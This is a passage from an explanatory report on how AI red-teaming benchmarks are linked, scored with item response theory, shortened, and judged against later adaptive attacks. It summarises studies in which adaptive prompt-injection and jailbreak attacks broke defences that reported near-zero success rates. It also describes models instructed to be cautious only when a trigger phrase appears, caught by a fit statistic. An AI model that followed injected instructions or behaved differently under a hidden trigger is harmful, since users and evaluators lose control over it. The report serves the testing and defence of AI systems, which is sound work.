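| Model H, second benchmark | 30% | 40% |

H did worse on the shared anchor items, so it is probably the less safe model. Since the two models look equally safe on the items that differ, the second benchmark's other items are probably easier to resist.

This reasoning holds only if the anchors are a fair sample of what both benchmarks test and are equally hard for equally robust models. If G's developers had trained it on the anchor items, G would look more robust than it is. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the quality-adjusted cost of AI services, guards against this kind of problem. It uses ten whole benchmarks as anchors between older and newer models, fixes their positions on the scale before adding other benchmarks, and then tests whether the anchors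 have shifted.

If two benchmarks have no items in common, researchers can compare them by running the same models on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this method to put 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks on one scale, with only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. If one model had been run only on benchmark A and another only on benchmark B, they could still be compared through other models that had been run on both.

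The links between benchmarks depend on how many models were tested on more than one of them, so Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. A new red-teaming benchmark in which almost no attack succeeds would be hard to place on the same scale as others for the same reason.

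*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% error in the link between two versions of a benchmark would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. It also shows that the link depends on the scale used for the scores. For six models that had taken both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gains on the two tests looked unequal in percentage points (a slope of 1.31) but nearly equal in log-odds (a slope of 0.98).

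### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test-taker together. Stanford AIMS Lab applies its two-parameter formula to red teaming by treating a resisted attack as a correct answer:

P(resist) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's robustness. The item's difficulty, b, is the level of robustness at which a model has a 50% chance of resisting it. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as robustness increases. Three items show what the two parameters do:

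| Item | Chance of resisting at θ = 0 | At θ = 1 | At θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| b = 1, a = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| b = 3, a = 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

The first two items are equally difficult, but the first separates weak models from strong ones much better. The third has the same discrimination as the first, but researchers learn little about these models from it because nearly all of them fail it.

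Software estimates θ, a and b from a table of which models resisted which items. Adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves θ − b unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and two benchmarks fitted separately will have different zero points. Researchers can align them using anchor items, which appear in both benchmarks. If the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.5 in the first fit and −0.3 in the second, adding 0.8 to every θ and b in the second fit gives both the same zero point. The unit of the scale is also arbitrary, so researchers also rescale one fit until the anchors' difficulties have the same spread in both. If the benchmarks share models instead of items, researchers match the models' θ values.

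After linking, a model's estimated robustness no longer depends on which items it was tested on. If every item had a discrimination of 1, a model with θ = 1 would have an ASR of 27% on items with a difficulty of 0 and 73% on items with a difficulty of 2. Apart from sampling error, IRT would estimate θ as 1 from either set.

IRT can also separate models that are close to a perfect score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to the results of 77 models on 1,000 human-written attacks. Of these models, 67 gave safe responses over 95% of the time, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Such large differences can come from very few items, since a model that is safe 99.9% of the time has failed on only one of the 1,000 attacks.

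These estimates are meaningful only if the formula's assumptions hold. *AI Cartography* (2026) lists two of them: each benchmark measures roughly one trait, and items are unrelated after accounting for that trait. Near-duplicate items break the second assumption. It also warns that many models are variants of a few base models, so they aren't independent and the estimates look more precise than they are.

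### What safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether different safety benchmarks measure the same trait. They collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark, and analysed how the models' eight values of θ varied together. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They preferred three:

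| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench largely measure the same thing, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and models score well by answering them. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

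The third factor is less certain. One version of the analysis supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle which number is right. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose judges work by matching fixed phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the judging method. The models were also not fully independent, since 36 of the 192 came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

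### Short tests

Once researchers know each item's parameters, they can pick a few informative items and skip the rest. The usual measure is Fisher information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Here P is the chance that a model with robustness θ resists the item. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when that chance is 50%, but only about 0.01 when it is 99%. With equal discrimination, an item that the model has a 50% chance of resisting gives about as much information as 25 items that it has a 99% chance of resisting. A fixed short test uses the same informative items for every model. An adaptive test updates the estimate of θ after each response and then uses the most informative item for that estimate.

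Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated items on one group of models, then used adaptive tests to rank ten others. The table compares those rankings with the full benchmarks' rankings, using Spearman's ρ:

| Benchmark | Items | Items used | Adaptive test | Same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
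| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six well-chosen items measured almost as well as 5,694 on AIR-Bench. But random items did just as well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, random items reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test reached only 0.82 with over 3,000.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found similar results. They built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. These tests had lower error than random tests of the same length, by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively selected items produced rankings that correlated with the full ranking at a ρ of 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 items, though, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection at predicting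 the full score on five of the eight benchmarks.

Careful selection therefore helps most when a test is very short. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that picking the best of many random subsets works especially well when researchers have results from only a few models, and stays competitive when they have results from hundreds or thousands. One reason may be that an item's discrimination is hard to estimate from a few models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised the share to 68%.

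### What short tests leave out

Short tests are built from items on which current models differ. An item that every current model resists doesn't help rank them, and both 2026 studies dropped such items before they began. But a red-teaming benchmark should also catch weaknesses that most models don't have. Suppose no current model is vulnerable to technique R. A short test would include no R items, and its ranking would match the full benchmark's perfectly. If a developer then released a model that failed every R item, the short test would miss a problem that the full benchmark would reveal.

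A weakness that only one model has may be missed for the same reason. If only one model in 77 fails an item, that item has little effect on the overall ranking, even though it may be the only item that exposes a serious flaw. Cutting down a software test suite can likewise cause it to miss rare faults.

On other benchmarks, short tests have also given inaccurate estimates of new models' overall scores. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tried 11 ways of predicting a model's full score from at most 50 items, on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled those used to build the test, nearly all the methods beat a simple average of random items. Taking a random sample and fitting a regression to it cut the error by 37%, more than most of the methods that chose items carefully. When the new models were better than all the earlier ones,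 most of the methods lost this advantage. One still beat the simple average consistently, but only modestly.

Spagliardi and colleagues accept that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that their items may not stay informative for future models. A developer could reasonably use a short test to check a model every few days during training, when a full run would cost too much. Before release, the developer should run the whole benchmark, including the items that every earlier model resisted.

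### When one scale is not enough

Linking can't put models A and B on a single scale, however many anchors the researchers use. In the two-parameter formula, the model with the higher θ is more likely to resist every item, as long as discrimination is positive. A resists 90% of P items and B resists 60%, so A should have the higher θ. But A resists only 20% of Q items and B resists all of them, which points to a higher θ for B. No choice of difficulties and positive discriminations can fit both results.

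*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses similar curves to combine scores from many benchmarks. It notes that these curves impose one ordering of models on every benchmark, and offers an optional correction for models that depart from it. Ho and colleagues found such departures in their own data. Claude models did better than their single scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The scale still predicted most scores well, but a single scale is less likely to work for red teaming, because models that refuse more harmful requests tend to answer fewer harmless ones. Spagliardi and colleagues also suggest that a model could resist direct requests for harmful content and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

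A researcher can instead give each model two traits. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a version of the formula that replaces a(θ − b) with a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b, so each item can depend on either trait or both. With one trait for P items and another for Q and R items, the formula could describe both A and B. However, each added trait requires more data to estimate, and the researcher still has to decide how much weight to give each trait before calling one model safer.

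Refusal needs a different change because a model can refuse too much or too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a curve for such tendencies that rises and then falls, so a model succeeds on an item only if its tendency lies between a lower and an upper limit. On a scale of caution, a harmful request would set a lower limit, and a harmless request that looks harmful would set an upper limit. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard could then share a scale, with the best position somewhere in the middle.

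Researchers can also use IRT to detect when a single number describes a model badly. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a model's pattern of results is, given its estimated θ. A model that fails easy items but resists hard ones gets an unusual value even if its overall ASR is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to be extremely cautious only on their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The statistic flagged at least 80% of these runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A red team could use the same check to find models whose results it should report separately for each technique.

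## Does a good result on a fixed benchmark predict resistance to new attacks?

The methods for linking benchmarks compare models on attacks that already exist. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how well it will resist attacks that nobody has written yet. In psychology, a test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, as when applicants with higher entrance exam marks later do better in their studies. A red-teaming benchmark has predictive validity if models with a lower ASR are better at resisting later attackers.

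A benchmark can predict how models will rank against new attacks without predicting their attack success rates (ASRs). Suppose three models have ASRs of 1%, 3% and 10% on a fixed set of attacks, and a new attack a year later succeeds against them 60%, 75% and 95% of the time. The benchmark would have helped a customer choose between the three, but anyone who took 1% as the risk of using the first model would have badly underestimated it.

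### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive evaluation the attacker changes the attacks in response to the target. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported ASRs near zero, using either fixed attacks or automated ones not adjusted to the defence.

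Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attacker, which proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to write better attacks. They also ran an online competition with over 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled the judge.

| How the defence works | Number tested | ASR under automated adaptive attack |
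|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for PI-Guard |
| Relies on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

On AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, by contrast, two of the prompt-based defences had ASRs as low as 1%, and one of the trained models had an ASR of 2%. Nasr and colleagues attribute the gap to developers using the same small sets of known attacks to build and test a defence, which tailors it to those attacks.

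Even the success rates of adaptive attacks can understate vulnerability. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario.

These results show that an ASR near zero on fixed attacks is poor evidence of safety, but they don't show how hard the same defences would be for an ordinary criminal to break. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and sometimes feedback such as a detector's confidence score, to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

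The study also can't show whether fixed benchmarks rank defences correctly. Most of the original ASRs were close to zero and most of the later ones were above 90%, so neither set varied enough to reveal a relationship. Nasr and colleagues also used different tests for different defences and warn against comparing the numbers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, ran a simpler experiment on one model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known injections much better than the previous version (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite, then tested the attacks on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack had an ASR of 11%, and the strongest new one had 81%.

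The team tested on tasks it had set aside, so the jump can't come from attacks that suited only the tasks used to write them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites. However, CAISI ran these tests only on the upgraded model. The older version might have done even worse, in which case the results from the fixed attacks correctly showed that the upgrade was an improvement but overstated how safe it was.

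### Adaptive attackers go out of date too

An adaptive attacker can still be too weak to reveal much about an agent's vulnerabilities. He et al. compared ASPIRE with two earlier automated attackers, VeriGrey and AgentXploit, and with a general-purpose agent that could revise its attacks freely. The targets were agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. None of the other three attackers exceeded an attack success rate of 0.7% in any setting, while ASPIRE reached 54.1% in its best setting on AgentDojo and 44.6% on AgentDyn.

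VeriGrey had worked well on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it succeeded 67.8% of the time on AgentDojo by a slightly different measure. A developer who tested the newer model with VeriGrey alone could have concluded that prompt injection was almost solved, when in fact the attacks were out of date.

The comparison with ASPIRE isn't quite fair, though. The earlier methods had to pursue the benchmark's fixed goals during its fixed user tasks, whereas ASPIRE chose its own goals and wrote the user's requests. Some of ASPIRE's advantage may therefore come from easier goals, and running every method on the same goals would show how much.

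Researchers who report a low adaptive ASR should therefore show that their attacker is effective, with evidence that it recently succeeded against a model of similar strength to the one being tested. Success against some other model isn't enough, since VeriGrey would have met that standard.

The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 are hard to interpret for this reason. None of the four adaptive attackers that Damianakis and Psounis tried succeeded against it in more than 6.2% of scenarios, although one of them, CtH, succeeded in nearly all scenarios against an open model. Haiku 5.5 may really be much more robust, or it may have been trained against similar attacks. Damianakis and Psounis say their figures aren't an upper limit on how often other kinds of attacker could succeed.

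### How a public benchmark loses value

A public benchmark can become contaminated, meaning that developers train a model on its items, either deliberately or because the items appear in text collected from the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an example from capability testing. Anthropic first reported training only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, then corrected this to say it had also trained on the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set that it hadn't trained on.

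In red teaming, contamination makes a model look safer. Suppose a model fails 60 of a benchmark's 200 items, for an ASR of 30%. Its developers then train it on half the items, including 30 that it failed, until it resists them all. The ASR falls to 15%, but if the model has only memorised those items, new attacks of the same kind will still succeed 30% of the time. Researchers can check for this by writing new items that closely match the old ones and comparing the ASR on each set.

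A benchmark can also lose value when developers use it only to choose between versions of a defence. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true ASR of 10%, on 100 items. If the results vary independently, the best version will have a measured ASR of about 5% by luck. HiddenLayer, a security company, makes the related point that public datasets give inflated detection rates for injection detectors as developers train the detectors on known attacks.

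Damianakis and Psounis sort attack techniques into six classes and report that the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to test defences cover only two to four of them. A developer could therefore tune a defence to pass such a benchmark without testing it on the other classes.

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets close to the best possible score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. A later model can't improve on that score, although the true rate on similar scenarios could still be 2.3%.

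Developers can delay saturation by testing without the extra safeguards. In browser tests reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with safeguards on and 31.5% with them off. Testing without safeguards leaves far more room to measure progress, although the result with them on is closer to what users would experience.

AI companies now acknowledge these problems. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's warning, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". They also cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for the point that static benchmarks saturate quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers adaptive attackers, outside red teams and a live bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. By contrast, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's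 April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services.

A company can run many tests and still miss weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in its system card, but was also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

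### Private and renewed items

Keeping a benchmark's items private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it doesn't make the attacks any newer. If CAISI had used a private set of injections similar to the existing ones, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably still have looked safe.

Keeping the items private is also difficult, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the items. Even if developers never see an item, those who can submit many versions can pick the luckiest one, as in the example with 20 defences. Outsiders also can't check private items for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues needed access to the requests to discover that many supposedly harmful ones were harmless.

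How much it helps to renew a benchmark's items depends on what changes. New wordings of old attacks can reveal that a model has memorised the originals, but only new techniques can show whether it resists ones its developers didn't prepare for. Replacing items also makes this year's attack success rate hard to compare with last year's, unless the builders keep some items unchanged as anchors.

Even a new set of attacks becomes static once researchers stop changing it. Damianakis and Psounis took 351 attacks that had worked on an undefended agent and ran them unchanged against each of three defences that control what the agent can do. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the defence. They call these rates a lower bound because nobody had adapted the attacks to the defences.

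Results also depend on which model was used to develop the new attacks. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the security company Gray Swan's public red-teaming platform, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer from one model to another. If benchmark builders collect attacks by breaking one model and then test several models on them, the model they broke will tend to look worst because every attack in the set is known to work on it.

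CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) suggests a partial solution. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues also describe, attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. Builders could therefore collect new items by attacking several of the most robust models available. These items should stay useful longer than ones that beat only weak models.

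### What fixed sets do well

Fixed sets take little compute to run. A full run of AgentDojo involves around 900 test cases, while AutoPI's full sweep made 305,400 calls to one target model and took 96 GPU-hours. This advantage may matter less as automated attackers improve, since He et al. report an average cost of $0.23 to $2.00 per confirmed vulnerability for ASPIRE.

Fixed sets are also repeatable, which makes them good at catching regressions, weaknesses that a new version of a model has and the previous version didn't. Suppose a developer tests two versions on the same 400 items. The old version fails 12. The new version fails 10 of those and 12 others, for a total of 22, so the ASR rises from 3% to 5.5%.

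If the developer had used a different set of 400 items for each version, a rise of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance, because its standard error would be about 1.4 points. With the same items, the developer can look at just the 14 results that changed, which split 12 to 2. If both versions were equally robust and the items were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. The developer can also read the 12 new failures and look for a common cause.

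An adaptive attacker is worse for comparing versions of a model because it may write different attacks for each version. A change in attack success rate (ASR) could then come from the model, the attacker or luck.

A high attack success rate on a fixed set is much more informative than a low one. If old, public attacks still work on a model, the developer has a problem to fix before paying for more elaborate testing.

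### Scores that track general capability

A safety score may improve because models are becoming more capable in general, rather than because developers have made them safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) reported that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) write that meta-analyses have found the same link for single-prompt ASRs. Their own tests ranked models differently with single prompts than with multi-turn conversations.

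CAISI found that robustness didn't consistently rise with capability in the competition, where over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded against every model at least once, but against some far more often than others. Greater capability can even raise the ASR, as it did when the coding agents reasoned for longer and completed more harmful tasks.

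A benchmark whose scores track capability could still predict which models will resist later attacks, if more capable models are harder to attack. But a developer could then make the same prediction from a mathematics test, and a better score would be no evidence that safety training had worked. Researchers should therefore check whether a safety benchmark predicts resistance better than capability alone does.

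### Scoring first and attacking later

Researchers could directly test whether benchmark scores predict resistance to new attacks by scoring a group of models now and attacking them later with methods that don't exist yet. They would need to keep exact copies of the models, because companies change and retire the versions they host. They would run several fixed benchmarks on each model, measure its general capability and publish their forecasts before the attacks begin.

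Six months later, several independent teams would attack the models using methods invented after the scoring date. The teams wouldn't know the scores, and each would have the same limits on attempts and computing power for every model. Like CAISI, they would develop their attacks on some tasks and measure the ASR on others. People would check the successes.

Each team should try one set of new attacks on all the models and then tailor further attacks to each model. The shared attacks would allow a cleaner comparison between models, while the tailored ones would be closer to what a determined attacker does. A benchmark might predict the results of one kind of attack better than the other.

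The researchers would then compare the forecasts with the models' later ASRs and ranking. A useful benchmark should give better forecasts than simply predicting the same average ASR for every model or predicting from capability alone. The competition gives some reason to expect the ranking to be easier to predict than the rates, because attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on less robust ones too. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's results shows that a forecast of the rate can be far off.

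The study would need many models. With 13, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. With 50, the range would narrow to roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Some of the models should also have middling or poor scores, so that the scores vary enough to reveal a relationship.

Repeating the attacks a year later with newer methods would show how quickly a benchmark's forecasts get worse and how often its builders need to replace its items.
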